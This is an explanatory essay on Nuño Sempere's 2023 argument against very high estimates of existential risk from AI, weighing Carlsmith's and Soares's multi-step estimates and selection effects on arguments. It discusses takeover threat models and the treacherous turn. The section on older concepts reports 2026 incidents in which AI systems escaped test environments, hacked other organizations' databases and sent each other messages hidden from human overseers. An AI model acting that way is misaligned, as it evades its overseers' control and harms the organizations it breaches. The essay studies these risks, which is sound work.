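# Nuño Sempere's 2023 case against high estimates of existential risk from AI

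## What Sempere argued and which estimates he had in mind

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. This includes a world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. People who study the risk often estimate its probability, informally called p(doom). Two people who give the same figure may be estimating different things. Some count only extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment. Some estimate the risk by 2070 or within this century, others over all time, and some assume that advanced AI will arrive.

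Most of these estimates depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. Forecasters define AGI differently too, so a probability of AGI by some date is only as clear as the definition it uses.

On 23 January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published an essay against the highest of these estimates, titled *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. In it he set down his reasons for feeling uneasy and acknowledged that some were only half worked out. He posted it on his blog and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism. That movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and has steered many people into work on AI risk.

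Sempere wrote as an insider. His forum profile (NunoSempere) says he started out forecasting on two public platforms, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, and now does most of his forecasting with the group Samotsvety. The podcaster Alethios, in *Nuño Sempere*, introduces him as one of its founding members. When the essay came out, he worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small nonprofit that builds tools for making estimates. He thanked his Samotsvety colleagues for discussing the subject with him and noted that the institute's other staff did not necessarily share his views. He had already examined the movement's grantmaking in a review of how one fund's grantees had done (2021) and a critique of a large funder's spending on criminal justice reform (2022). The AI essay has the highest score of anything on his profile, 438 points.

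He also posted it on The Motte, a forum for debating contested subjects, under the title *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, and asked readers for their perspectives, including whether he was "the crazy one".

### The claim and the numbers

Sempere gives an 80% chance of doom by 2070 as an example of the estimates he distrusts. Near the end of the essay, he concludes that probabilities of 70% or 80% and up for AI catastrophe "within our lifetimes" are "probably just incorrect, insofar as a probability can be incorrect". That qualification matters because no single event can refute a probability between 0 and 100%. If humanity is still here in 2070, someone who said 80% can answer that the 20% outcome happened. Sempere therefore sets out to attack the reasoning behind such estimates.

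The 2070 deadline also matters. A commenter who had worked in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization known for very pessimistic forecasts, disagreed with Sempere's verdict, finding the case for extremely high risk very strong but the reasoning about *when* much more uncertain. Someone can put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 90% and the chance of one by 2070 much lower, and Sempere's sentence is only about the second estimate. The commenter also read the sentence as a claim that almost nobody could have the evidence needed for an extreme belief. That is stronger than what Sempere wrote, because he included the word "probably". Still, his reasons concern widely circulated arguments and the people who circulate them, so they have little bearing on someone who reached 80% in another way.

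Commenters disagreed about how many people held such high estimates. One doubted that anyone thought doom close to certain, though an April Fools' Day post could be read that way. Another said that near-certainty was a fairly marginal view and that most people working on AI safety put the risk well below 80%. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization close to the movement, gave a personal estimate of around 5%. So Sempere was arguing against a minority view, though the MIRI commenter did defend the high estimates in the discussion.

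Sempere also talked at a social event to someone who gave a 96% chance of doom from AGI by 2070 and who had done badly on a calibration tool published by the funder Open Philanthropy. A well-calibrated person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should turn out true. Sempere labels the story an anecdote, and it is the only evidence of poor calibration he offers. He has no data showing that people with high p(doom) are worse calibrated than people with low p(doom), and he doesn't claim to. A bad score on a calibration exercise also wouldn't prove much about one forecast on a different subject with a deadline decades away.

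Sempere estimates about a 40% chance that it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build advanced AI systems that seek power, and about a 10% chance of doom. The first forecast closely follows the opening step of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Sempere does not explain how he reached either figure, and he gives no separate date for the 10%.

If the 10% shares the 2070 deadline, and if doom requires such systems to exist, then Sempere's two figures imply a 25% chance of doom once the systems are feasible (0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25). Someone who puts doom by 2070 at 80% must think the technology at least 80% likely to arrive by then. Sempere puts that likelihood at 40%, so his estimate of doom could not exceed 40% even if he thought the technology certain to kill everyone. A large part of his disagreement with the pessimists is therefore about timing. If he became sure that the systems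 would be feasible by 2070 but thought them no more dangerous, his p(doom) would rise from 10% to 25%.

Sempere writes that existential risk from AGI is important, but that something has gone wrong when people see it as "all but assured". On The Motte he wrote, even more mildly, that the considerations show that the specifics of how a catastrophe would develop are "still up in the air".

### The reasons he gave

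Sempere gives three main reasons for doubting high estimates of existential risk from AI. First, he distrusts long chains of reasoning built on fuzzy concepts, especially in forecasts that reach far ahead, because each step can look sound even as the terms change meaning. Second, he doubts that the balance of existing arguments is a good guide to the risk, because a small and clever community has spent years producing arguments for AI risk and no community has put comparable effort into arguments against it. Third, he distrusts the social dynamics of that community, in which he thinks agreeing that doom is likely and near is mistaken for being rational.

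Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning, but he doesn't reject decomposition, the practice of splitting a forecast into steps, giving each step a probability and combining them. If anything, he thinks people use it too little. People with high estimates tend to call AI doom disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things would be enough to cause it, because they see so many ways for things to go wrong. Sempere leans toward calling it conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen. He points out that a large catastrophe caused by AI is one event and human extinction given such a catastrophe is a further one, so an estimate should model them separately. He was uneasy that people around him treated a blog post by Nate Soares of MIRI as having settled the case against decomposition.

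He also drafted decompositions of the risk for Samotsvety to use. In the simplest, forecasters estimate whether AGI will be a big deal, whether it will then lead to problems, and whether those problems will be existential. A slower-moving version goes from advancing capabilities to social problems, then to a great catastrophe, then to extinction. Another starts with the probability a given model yields, and forecasters then consider whether the model's concepts are robust enough to support a chain of inference, and what the risk would be if they are not. He left all of them blank, so a reader who fills them in with high numbers will get a high result.

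That last template rests on a distinction that Sempere puts under "miscellanea". An in-model probability is what an argument or model yields if it is taken as correct. An all-things-considered probability is what a person believes after allowing for the chance that the argument or model is wrong. For example, Sempere says he might put his own curves into a well-known model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, get a figure, and then add further uncertainty. His "weak impression" is that some of the most convinced people skip this last step.

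The other minor reasons are more uneven. Sempere doubts that anyone can forecast dynamics across decades with good accuracy, and he worries that AI might prove dangerous in a way nobody had described. Though a forecaster himself, he has more sympathy for other tools when it comes to long-term decisions. But inaccuracy is a reason to lower an estimate of 80% only if the sensible starting point, before anyone builds a model, is well below 80%, and Sempere never argues for a starting point.

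Sempere's argument from unknown unknowns has a similar problem. He thinks they mostly delay AGI, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could break the supply chains it depends on. He grants that some could speed it up, and adds that the higher a person's probability is, the more unknown unknowns should move it back toward 50%. Applied consistently, this reasoning would also raise his own 10% estimate toward 50%. The argument about delay avoids this objection, but it lowers only the probability of catastrophe by a given date. If a catastrophe were delayed from 2060 to 2090, it would fall outside a 2070 forecast but would still happen.

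He also defends what he calls updating on virtue, which means judging from a person's honesty and care whether they argue in good faith or from a wish to control, and weighting their arguments accordingly. He had in mind people he met around a rationality camp he had taken part in. He calls the resulting discount personal and doesn't necessarily expect it to generalize, so a reader without that history has no obvious reason to apply it. He says less about the AI industry. He would like to know what people there conclude just from working with the best models, but many of these people have already absorbed the safety community's worries, and he saw no easy way to separate the two influences.

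### What he conceded

Sempere acknowledges the weaknesses of his case near the top. He warns that putting a feeling into words can turn into rationalizing it, and he suspects that his unease came before his reasons. He would therefore prefer to update on the unease itself rather than on the reasons he found for it afterwards. That may be sound practice for someone with a good forecasting record and years of exposure to the people in question, but it doesn't help a stranger, who has only the reasons to go on.

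Sempere also admits that he was answering an "imperfectly digested" version of a worldview he had met between 2016 and 2019, around MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and the website LessWrong, and that perhaps nobody still held it. He writes that he was largely arguing with his past self. People working on AI safety in 2023 might well have had more nuanced views. This is probably his most damaging concession, because an argument against a 2016 case for doom does not automatically apply to someone who reached an estimate of 80% by studying later systems.

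A commenter who had given Sempere feedback on the text said the essay was closer to a complaint that a lot of extreme thinking seemed fishy than to a model of what AI would do over the next twenty years. The commenter thought that was fine for this piece, but wanted to see such a model.

Sempere wrote that he might have lost the ability to update on other people's object-level arguments, meaning arguments about AI itself rather than about the people who make them. By his own reasoning, if a lopsided process produces the arguments for doom, he would expect to hear another good one whether or not doom is likely, so hearing it need not change his mind. He suggested that he could make predictions and see which ways of thinking best anticipated AI progress, investigate for himself, for instance by playing with the most advanced models, or defer to people he trusted on independent grounds, such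 as the pseudonymous writer Gwern. When pressed in the comments, he added that empirical evidence, mathematical proof and very compelling arguments would still shift his view, and that weak or fuzzy arguments would do so much less.

Each of these could change his estimate, but they affect different parts of it. Watching AI progress tests the 40% quite directly but gives less evidence about the one in four, which depends on what powerful systems do once they exist.

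Sempere also feared that his own essay would suffer from the imbalance it describes, since he had spent a few days on it and a whole community could easily spend a few cumulative weeks on rebuttals. He said afterwards that he had half expected an unpleasant swarm of responses but didn't get one.

### What he would do differently

Sempere did not think that the gap between his number and the pessimists' mattered "all that much for practical purposes". A 10% chance of losing everything is a very large risk, and a commenter added that even 5% should plausibly remain civilization's top priority. Sempere's skepticism changed his views only modestly. He became slightly more concerned about unknown unknowns and about dangers other than AI. He looked more favorably on measures that make civilization sturdier in general, such as bunkers, because they might protect against a wider range of threats,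 including ones nobody has thought of. He preferred the aim of getting humanity safely through the 21st century to a single-minded alarm about AGI.

Another commenter thought that moving from 90% to 10% could change more than Sempere supposed. This objection has some merit. At 90%, money spent on preventing pandemics or nuclear war mostly protects a world that AI would probably soon end anyway. At 10%, the world would probably survive AI, so work on those other risks becomes roughly as worthwhile as work on AI.

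His later work follows the second picture. He now runs Sentinel, which Alethios describes as a free early-warning system for large-scale catastrophes, including pandemics, wars and financial turmoil. In a later comment on the forum, he still treats it as an open question whether the largest risks will come from where people expect them or from somewhere nobody was looking.

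## Checking the reasoning: multi-step estimates and unclear concepts

Sempere had Joe Carlsmith's decomposition in mind when he called AI doom more conjunctive than disjunctive. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He worries about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. His argument has six premises, and he assigns each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

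| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
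| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six numbers multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't quite fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%.

If the first premise were certain, Carlsmith's estimates for the other five would give a risk of about 8%, and Sempere's would give about 25%. Sempere therefore thought these systems would be more dangerous than Carlsmith did, though he thought they were less likely to arrive.

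For the six premises to yield 80%, they would have to average about 96% each. Few people are comfortable giving numbers that high six times, so this kind of decomposition tends to produce low estimates. Sempere thought this could be because the method is biased or because the catastrophe really does need several things to happen. He thought a forecaster should give some weight to each explanation.

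### Does multiplying steps bias the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, makes the case for bias in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall. By March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while the odds on prediction markets were about 75%.

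According to Yudkowsky, people forget to assume success at all the earlier stages when they estimate the probability of a late one. Even people who remember this underestimate how much those successes would change their minds. They also overlook alternative routes to the outcome. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the idea, points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. Finally, Yudkowsky says people avoid extreme probabilities, so a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

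These are real mistakes, but they don't prove that the method usually gives answers that are too low. Silver's forecast is a single case, chosen after it had failed, and Yudkowsky grants that a low number may have been reasonable at first. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. One LessWrong writer thinks such estimates come out too low, but had found no good evidence that they do so systematically.

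Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He warned that people may fail to update enough on earlier premises and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. He also pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide steps that all have to happen. As a check, he cut his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

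A better test is what a pessimist gets from the same method. Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praising it but calling its 5% estimate much too low. For a three-premise version, he gave 85% to the technology arriving in time, 95% to alignment being hard and 95% to catastrophe following, which multiply to about 77%. Soares and Carlsmith therefore get very different answers from the same number of steps. Most of the gap comes from the second premise, which Soares puts at 95% and Carlsmith at 35%, and the third, which they put at 95% and 20%.

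### Which outcome needs many things to go right?

Soares also objects to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs many steps. He argues this in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published under his forum name, So8res (2022), which Sempere's friends treated as decisive. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI "in our lifetimes" above 90%, because he thinks survival requires a long run of successes. Some leading organization must know a way to use AGI to prevent disaster and have enough time to carry it out. Researchers must spot every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organization must also tell real solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure, without leaking the technology to less careful groups.

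The estimate depends heavily on whether catastrophe or survival is assumed to require every step. Suppose there are six independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all six happen is about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If catastrophe requires all six, its chance is about 26%, but if survival requires all six, the chance of catastrophe is about 74%.

Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that humanity handles AI competently, in which case each step toward survival has a 95% chance of going well, and that each has a 35% chance otherwise. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six go well is now about 55%, so the chance of catastrophe drops from 74% to 45%. If catastrophe instead requires six such steps, correlation raises its probability from 26% to 55%. Ignoring correlation therefore makes estimates like Carlsmith's too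 low and estimates like Soares's too high.

Soares accepts this. He says the steps are correlated because they depend on the world's general competence, which he rates very low, partly because of the US government's response to COVID. He adds that listing more problems can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence. His estimate therefore depends mainly on that one judgment, and the length of the list adds much less support than it seems to. He gives no probabilities for the individual conditions, and he says some can make up for others, since a good enough technical solution might remove the need for good coordination.

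A commenter on Soares's post noticed that it never states a crucial premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Without that premise, people could fail to align a system and still survive by stopping it. Carlsmith treats this as an open question and puts the probability of disempowerment at only 40% even after $1 trillion of damage, because such a disaster could prompt recalls, new laws or international bans. One of Sempere's commenters made a similar point about takeover stories that depend on nanotechnology or engineered germs. The AI would need materials, a laboratory and working designs, and people could cut its power or fight back.

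Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who defended high estimates in the comments on Sempere's essay, answered the objection on Soares's post. He argued that human scientific ability is a recent accident of evolution that machines should easily beat, much as Go programs went from their first win against a professional to beating everyone in about a year. He developed the case in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), where he calls it disjunctive because an advantage in speed or in mathematics could be enough on its own for AI to outperform people at science. This is a good reason to expect AI to surpass human scientists, but a weaker reason to think it could defeat everyone who controls the laboratories and the power supply. Soares's framing will seem natural to readers who accept that last step, but those who doubt it have reason to prefer Carlsmith's.

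*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, when he could ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. With a 2070 deadline, the two questions can have different answers. If dangerous systems exist in 2069 and nobody knows how to control them, humanity has avoided catastrophe so far but is not safe.

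Calling a risk disjunctive can also inflate estimates of it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to an outcome and gets a very high total. Ten independent routes at 3% each give a 26% chance that at least one happens, while ten at 10% each give 65%. People seldom do this calculation explicitly, so the overestimate is easy to miss.

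Bensinger did not claim that Soares had settled the matter. In his comment on Sempere's essay he separated four claims that Sempere's friends might have been running together:

- Soares's arguments are convincing.
- They are so airtight that no reasonable person could disagree.
- Multi-stage reasoning is unreliable in general, unless there are strong prior reasons to think a scenario is conjunctive or unlikely.
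- Nothing should ever count as conjunctive.

Bensinger accepted the first and third and rejected the other two. He and Sempere agreed on the narrow complaint that people were wrong to treat Carlsmith's method as debunked.

They still disagreed about how good Soares's arguments are. Sempere reread the post and found many statements of what Soares believes but few mechanisms or counterarguments, so he had to judge each condition by how plausible it sounded. For instance, he doubted that the COVID response was the right comparison, because he thought the Department of Defense would probably handle an AGI threat and considered it much more competent. This is a fair criticism of a post that Soares calls a toy model. Carlsmith argues for most of his premises at length, though he too gives his 65% for timing without defending it.

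### Ideas older than the technology

Sempere's second worry is about the concepts used in the steps. In many of the arguments he had absorbed, the AI resembled AIXI or Eurisko. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favors the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Eurisko was a program from around 1980 that looked for useful rules of thumb and could revise the rules guiding its own search. Today's systems instead come from deep learning, in which a training process adjusts a huge number of numerical settings in a network until it performs well.

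Sempere thought AIXI and Eurisko were good for suggesting what could go wrong but couldn't demonstrate that it would. He listed five concerns that might not apply by default to near-term systems:

- alien values
- a desire for total world domination
- convergence to a utility function, meaning that the system ends up acting as if it were maximizing a single consistent score
- the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop
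- self-improvement.

The behavior of recent models supports some of these more than others. An EA Forum writer who updated their p(doom) in 2026 describes AI systems that broke out of their test environments, hacked into other organizations' databases and sent each other messages designed to be invisible to human overseers. The hidden messages are evidence for one ingredient of a treacherous turn, deceiving the people in charge. The incidents show no sign of the other ingredient, a long period of good behavior while the system waits for its chance. This is only weak reassurance, since a system that was waiting would look well behaved.

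The evidence on alien values is mixed. According to the same writer, the systems admitted that some of these actions were morally wrong, so they seem to understand human morality, but that did not stop them. Self-improvement looks more plausible than it did in 2023, because AI has since produced major results in mathematics and computer science, which AI research draws on. AI could therefore speed up the development of its successors, even if no program rewrites itself as Eurisko did. The incidents give little support to the other two concerns, because a system can break a rule to finish a task without wanting to rule the world or having one consistent goal.

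Bensinger thinks deep learning makes the overall picture worse, because developers get a capable system without understanding how it reasons and have few ways to control what goes on inside it. Sempere replied that a system that does the kinds of things its training rewarded seemed safer to him than an equally capable one built to maximize a formula that nobody knows how to write correctly. He gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, as an example of the safer kind. Bensinger answered that GPT-3 was not an AGI, so its mild behavior was weak evidence about how an AGI built by the same method would behave. The 2026 incidents favor Bensinger on this point, since newer deep-learning systems have done things that GPT-3 could not.

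### From unlimited intelligence to the next few decades

Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous and that continued progress would eventually produce one. He objects to using this argument to predict specific disasters in the near future. Dangers that would be overwhelming from such a system might first appear in milder forms, and one can't infer when those dangers will arrive from a forecast of when AI will pass human level.

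The incidents of 2026 fit this expectation, since they did harm without causing a catastrophe. They made the EA Forum writer more hopeful about one part of the problem, because companies and officials had started to respond. The writer still put only a 30% chance on people identifying a rogue superintelligence and stopping it in time.

Bensinger replies that mild early systems help only if people use the extra time well. He thinks skeptics often treat reasons to expect dangerous AI later as reasons to think it will never come. He asked Sempere what AI could do to save the world five or more years before AGI could end it. That is a good question for anyone reassured by early, mild failures. The recalls and bans Carlsmith describes are one possible answer, but they depend on governments acting on the warning.

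Under the heading "AGI, so what?", Sempere also raised the possibility that AI could meet some agreed definition of AGI and still change the world no more than the industrial revolution did, with people adapting to it as they adapted to electricity and the internet. Bensinger thought the comparison was poor because a steam engine can't do science. He expected that a system that could match human physicists would soon do the other sciences too and surpass people at them. Sempere's scenario is most useful as a warning that a forecaster who gives a high probability to AGI under a definition that is easy to meet can't assign the same probability to a catastrophe that needs much stronger systems.

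He uses a land tax to illustrate the general problem. The supply of land is fixed, and the value of a site apart from its buildings doesn't depend on what its owner does, so a tax on that value shouldn't distort anyone's decisions. This reasoning seems airtight, but someone has to measure the site's value separately from everything built on it, and that can introduce inefficiency. Sempere also cites the economist David Friedman for a subtler flaw, involving how the tax rewards improvements when several people contribute to them. He thinks such problems get worse in forecasts ten or thirty years ahead, as the concepts "shift like sand under your feet".

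The analogy is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't show whether an estimate should go up or down. A land tax that is hard to measure might still be better than an income tax. Likewise, a vague idea of "power-seeking" could lead a forecaster to miss dangers as easily as to imagine them.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Sempere's distinction between in-model and all-things-considered probabilities comes down to a weighted average. If w is the chance that a model is right, then:

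P = w × p(in model) + (1 − w) × p(if the model is wrong)

Suppose someone's model gives an 80% chance of doom, and they would estimate 5% if the model were wrong. If they think the model has a 50% chance of being right, their overall estimate is 42.5%. To get down to 10%, they would have to give the model only about a 7% chance of being right. The general point that models can fail isn't enough to justify rejecting the model almost entirely.

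The fallback number matters just as much. Carlsmith points out that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, so refuting an argument for doom doesn't show that we are safe. Sempere's remark that unknown unknowns should push high probabilities toward 50% suggests a much higher fallback than 5%. With a fallback of 50%, giving the model a 50% chance of being right lowers an 80% estimate to 65%, and no amount of doubt brings it below 50%. Discounting Carlsmith's estimate could also count the same doubt twice, because he had already tried to allow for his general suspicion of such specific stories about the future when he chose his numbers.

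The EA Forum writer's update shows how much an estimate can depend on the discount applied to a model's result. The writer estimated the chance that each of eleven reasons why doom might not happen would fail, then multiplied those chances to get 42.22%. The eleven chances average about 92% each, so an estimate with many steps doesn't have to produce a tiny number. A year earlier the same approach had given about 37.5%, which the writer then cut to 3.38%, partly because past predictions of the end of the world had failed and industry insiders seemed unworried. In 2026 the writer dropped both of those reasons and kept only a discount for the views of superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions. Their median forecast for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. The writer gave that figure 60% of the weight and the model 40%, which produced 17.42%.

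Most of the rise from 3.38% therefore came from the writer changing how they discount, and they admit that the 60% is largely arbitrary. The previous year's weight of 80%, with the same view of AI, would have given about 9%, close to Sempere's figure. The forecasters' event also differs from doom, since a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to recover.

Model error can also lead to underestimating risk, as it did in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 timelines model, "bio anchors". Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AGI and how quickly developers would get access to that much, and her forecast centered on the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged the model's premises "impressively correct" but its conclusion twenty years too late, mainly because it underestimated how quickly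 better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed. In the podcast version (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), he says that the 2050s forecast no longer seems plausible and that current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Alexander compares Cotra's forecast with newer ones, so the size of the error could still change. But anyone who had followed Sempere's hunch that unknown unknowns mostly delay AGI would have moved her date later, while forecasts have since moved earlier.

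But a mistake about timing has only a limited effect on the total. If the probability of Carlsmith's first premise rises from 65% to 95% and the others stay the same, his estimate goes from about 5% to about 7.5%. To get near 80%, he would also have to change his mind about how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a system that had gone wrong.

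## Checking the source: who produces the arguments and under what pressure

Sempere's second reason for doubt is what he calls a selection effect on arguments. Even a reader who checks every step of Carlsmith's or Soares's reasoning sees only the arguments that somebody wrote down, and those favor the side with more people looking for arguments and spreading them.

### How the balance tilts

Sempere explains the effect with excerpts from a conversation among Samotsvety forecasters. One of them imagines a person who hears the case for AI risk and immediately thinks the chance can't be more than one in a million. That person will probably do something else rather than spend years as a dissident in a field they consider pointless. The people who stay are mostly those who found the first arguments plausible, and over time they work out replies to the usual objections.

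A newcomer who raises doubts then gets a prepared answer. The objection may well be weak, since the newcomer has only just thought of it, but the same person might have built a much stronger case after several years of work. Sempere worried most about losing knowledgeable people this way, such as neuroscientists who doubt that bigger networks will be enough, or engineers who find progress in machine learning plodding. Developments since 2023 have counted against the engineers' objection, so some of the missing arguments would have turned out to be wrong.

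The Samotsvety discussion includes a comparison with Christian apologists, who defend Christian belief by argument. Far more people argue full time for Christianity than against it, so the apologists will often seem to be winning, even to a fair-minded listener. One participant recalled taking a long time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God and then to see why they fail. By this account, Aquinas wrote the proofs to reassure priests who might be doubting, and they succeeded because the subject is so hard to grasp.

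Sempere had heard enthusiasts say that they can convince anyone of AI doom, but only one person at a time, because each newcomer has their own reasons for rejecting it. He thinks a lopsided debate would look like this from the inside. A commenter who summarized the essay gave an example with made-up numbers, in which a skeptic arrives with 20 units of evidence, the community answers with 50, and the skeptic gives in. Nobody adds up the evidence from all the skeptics, which might total 100 units.

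Sempere also linked to a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell that describes the process more exactly. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted its central passage on LessWrong in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. In Trammell's model, how compelling an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who find the first round of arguments compelling enough go on to a second, and the others drop out. After a few rounds, most of those who know the deeper arguments are believers, because only people who found the earlier rounds compelling heard them.

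As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people start on a five-step argument and each step convinces 80% of those who hear it. About 410 people hear the fifth step and about 328 accept it. So 80% of the people who have heard the whole argument believe it, although it has convinced only about a third of the original group. Each skeptic dropped out at a step that 80% of listeners accept, and so looks unreasonable to the believers. Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling position".

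The filter works the same way when the argument is sound. A Samotsvety forecaster remembered similar ready-made replies from debates with creationists, where the people with the prepared answers were right. The forecaster therefore concluded only that feeling that one's own side wins every exchange is poor evidence. If well-informed people generally tended to move toward one side, that would be better evidence.

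A LessWrong commenter, Raemon, told Noosphere89 that the quality of critics' arguments is also evidence. Raemon had not fully accepted the case for AI risk, suspecting that clever people could make it convincing even if it was false. After four years of reading critics' replies, Raemon concluded that many had not understood the main points, and became more worried. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence, but thought the selection effect was strong enough that arguments could provide only limited evidence either way. Trammell's filter would also produce bad criticism, since the people who leave early never learn the argument well enough to criticize it properly.

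### When the imbalance fades

Bensinger accepted that selection effects exist but thought they were a minor factor here. He argued that having ten times as many people looking for reasons to worry matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because few possibilities are left unexamined by then.

One invented example illustrates both his point and Sempere's. Suppose there are twelve equally strong arguments on each side, and a search effort of e finds a share 1 − exp(−e) of them, so each additional unit of effort finds fewer new arguments. A reader starts with a 10% estimate of doom, multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each argument in favor and divides them by 1.5 for each argument against. A reader who heard all 24 would stay at 10%.

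| Effort for and against | Arguments found for doom | Arguments found against | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0.3 | 11 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 and 3 | 12 | 11 | 14% |

In both rows, one side works ten times as hard as the other. In the first row, readers who treat the visible arguments as the whole set end up close to the estimates Sempere distrusts, although the full set gives them no reason to change their estimate. In the second row, the same imbalance hardly matters. The important factor is how thoroughly the skeptical side has searched, and readers can't learn that by comparing the size of the two camps.

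Bensinger thought the skeptical side might even have received more effort, though of a shallower kind, like the effort people put into finding arguments for a casual debate at work or a newspaper column. That shallowness weakens his reply. If six of the twelve skeptical arguments take years of full-time work to find, casual effort will find at most the other six, however many people join in. With twelve arguments on one side and six on the other, the reader in the example ends up at 56%.

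He also thought that effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong) look harder for flaws in their own arguments than apologists do. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* is some evidence for this, since it sets out the standard argument, lists the gaps in it, and asks readers for their views. But its author thinks some of the gaps can probably be filled, and someone who thinks the argument is basically wrong might look for flaws elsewhere.

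Skeptics have been writing more. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that the bad chatbot behavior they present as evidence of alien drives looks distinctly human. On LessWrong, *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* divides the case for doom into bad arguments and weak ones. Its author calls an estimate of 2–20% "very low" compared with most people on the site. The skeptical case is therefore easier to find than Sempere's essay suggests, although the LessWrong author expects the post to be unpopular there.

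### Who has a reason to argue what

Sempere answered Bensinger by pointing out that Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" pays anyone to explain why he is wrong. People worried about AI risk do have several organizations. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay hostile to them, counts Palisade Research, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety among their lobbyists and activists.

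Bensinger replied that he had published a long list of reasons to worry less. Another commenter thought this one post meant little compared with everything else Bensinger and MIRI had written about the danger. Bensinger objected that writing a lot about the danger doesn't show that anyone has filtered the evidence, since people who honestly believe the risk is extreme will mostly write about why. To discount their arguments, a critic needs some explanation of how they came to believe this.

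His history of MIRI doesn't fit the idea of a group paid to be gloomy. He said MIRI started out wanting to build AGI as quickly as possible, and Yudkowsky changed his mind within its first few years. Its first big donor, the technology investor Peter Thiel, had taken its members for techno-optimists and stopped funding them within a few years because they had become too pessimistic. This is an insider's account, and it has little outside support. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) finds signs of regret in a talk Thiel gave at the Oxford Union, but the blogger calls that reading speculative.

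If Bensinger's account is right, it explains the founders' views better than those of later recruits. MIRI's leaders became pessimists even though it put them at some disadvantage, but someone who joined in 2020 knew what MIRI believed and probably applied because they agreed. Trammell's filter would apply to that person even if nobody had ever made money from pessimism.

Bensinger also went through the incentives of other groups:

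- Machine-learning researchers have financial and social reasons to say their work isn't dangerous, and he thought this was the most important bias because outsiders naturally defer to them.
- Academics gain little from the subject, since top journals rarely publish on it, so most of them ignore it.
- Journalists do well out of sensational stories in either direction, probably more so out of frightening ones.
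- Within effective altruism, worrying about AI looked cranky around 2010. By 2023 the leadership and the biggest funders were very worried, so members had reason to look worried too, though preferably less so than MIRI.

Bensinger concluded that these pressures probably produce somewhat more arguments against AI risk than for it, at least among intellectuals. But a researcher who avoids the subject produces no skeptical arguments, and Bensinger himself thought "moderate and respectable" researchers often prefer to say nothing. Machine learning could therefore be full of people who dismiss the risk but have written little against it, which is the situation Sempere describes. The fourth item is also awkward for Sempere, because if the movement rewards medium-sized estimates, its social pressure pushes people toward numbers like his own 10% more than toward 80%.

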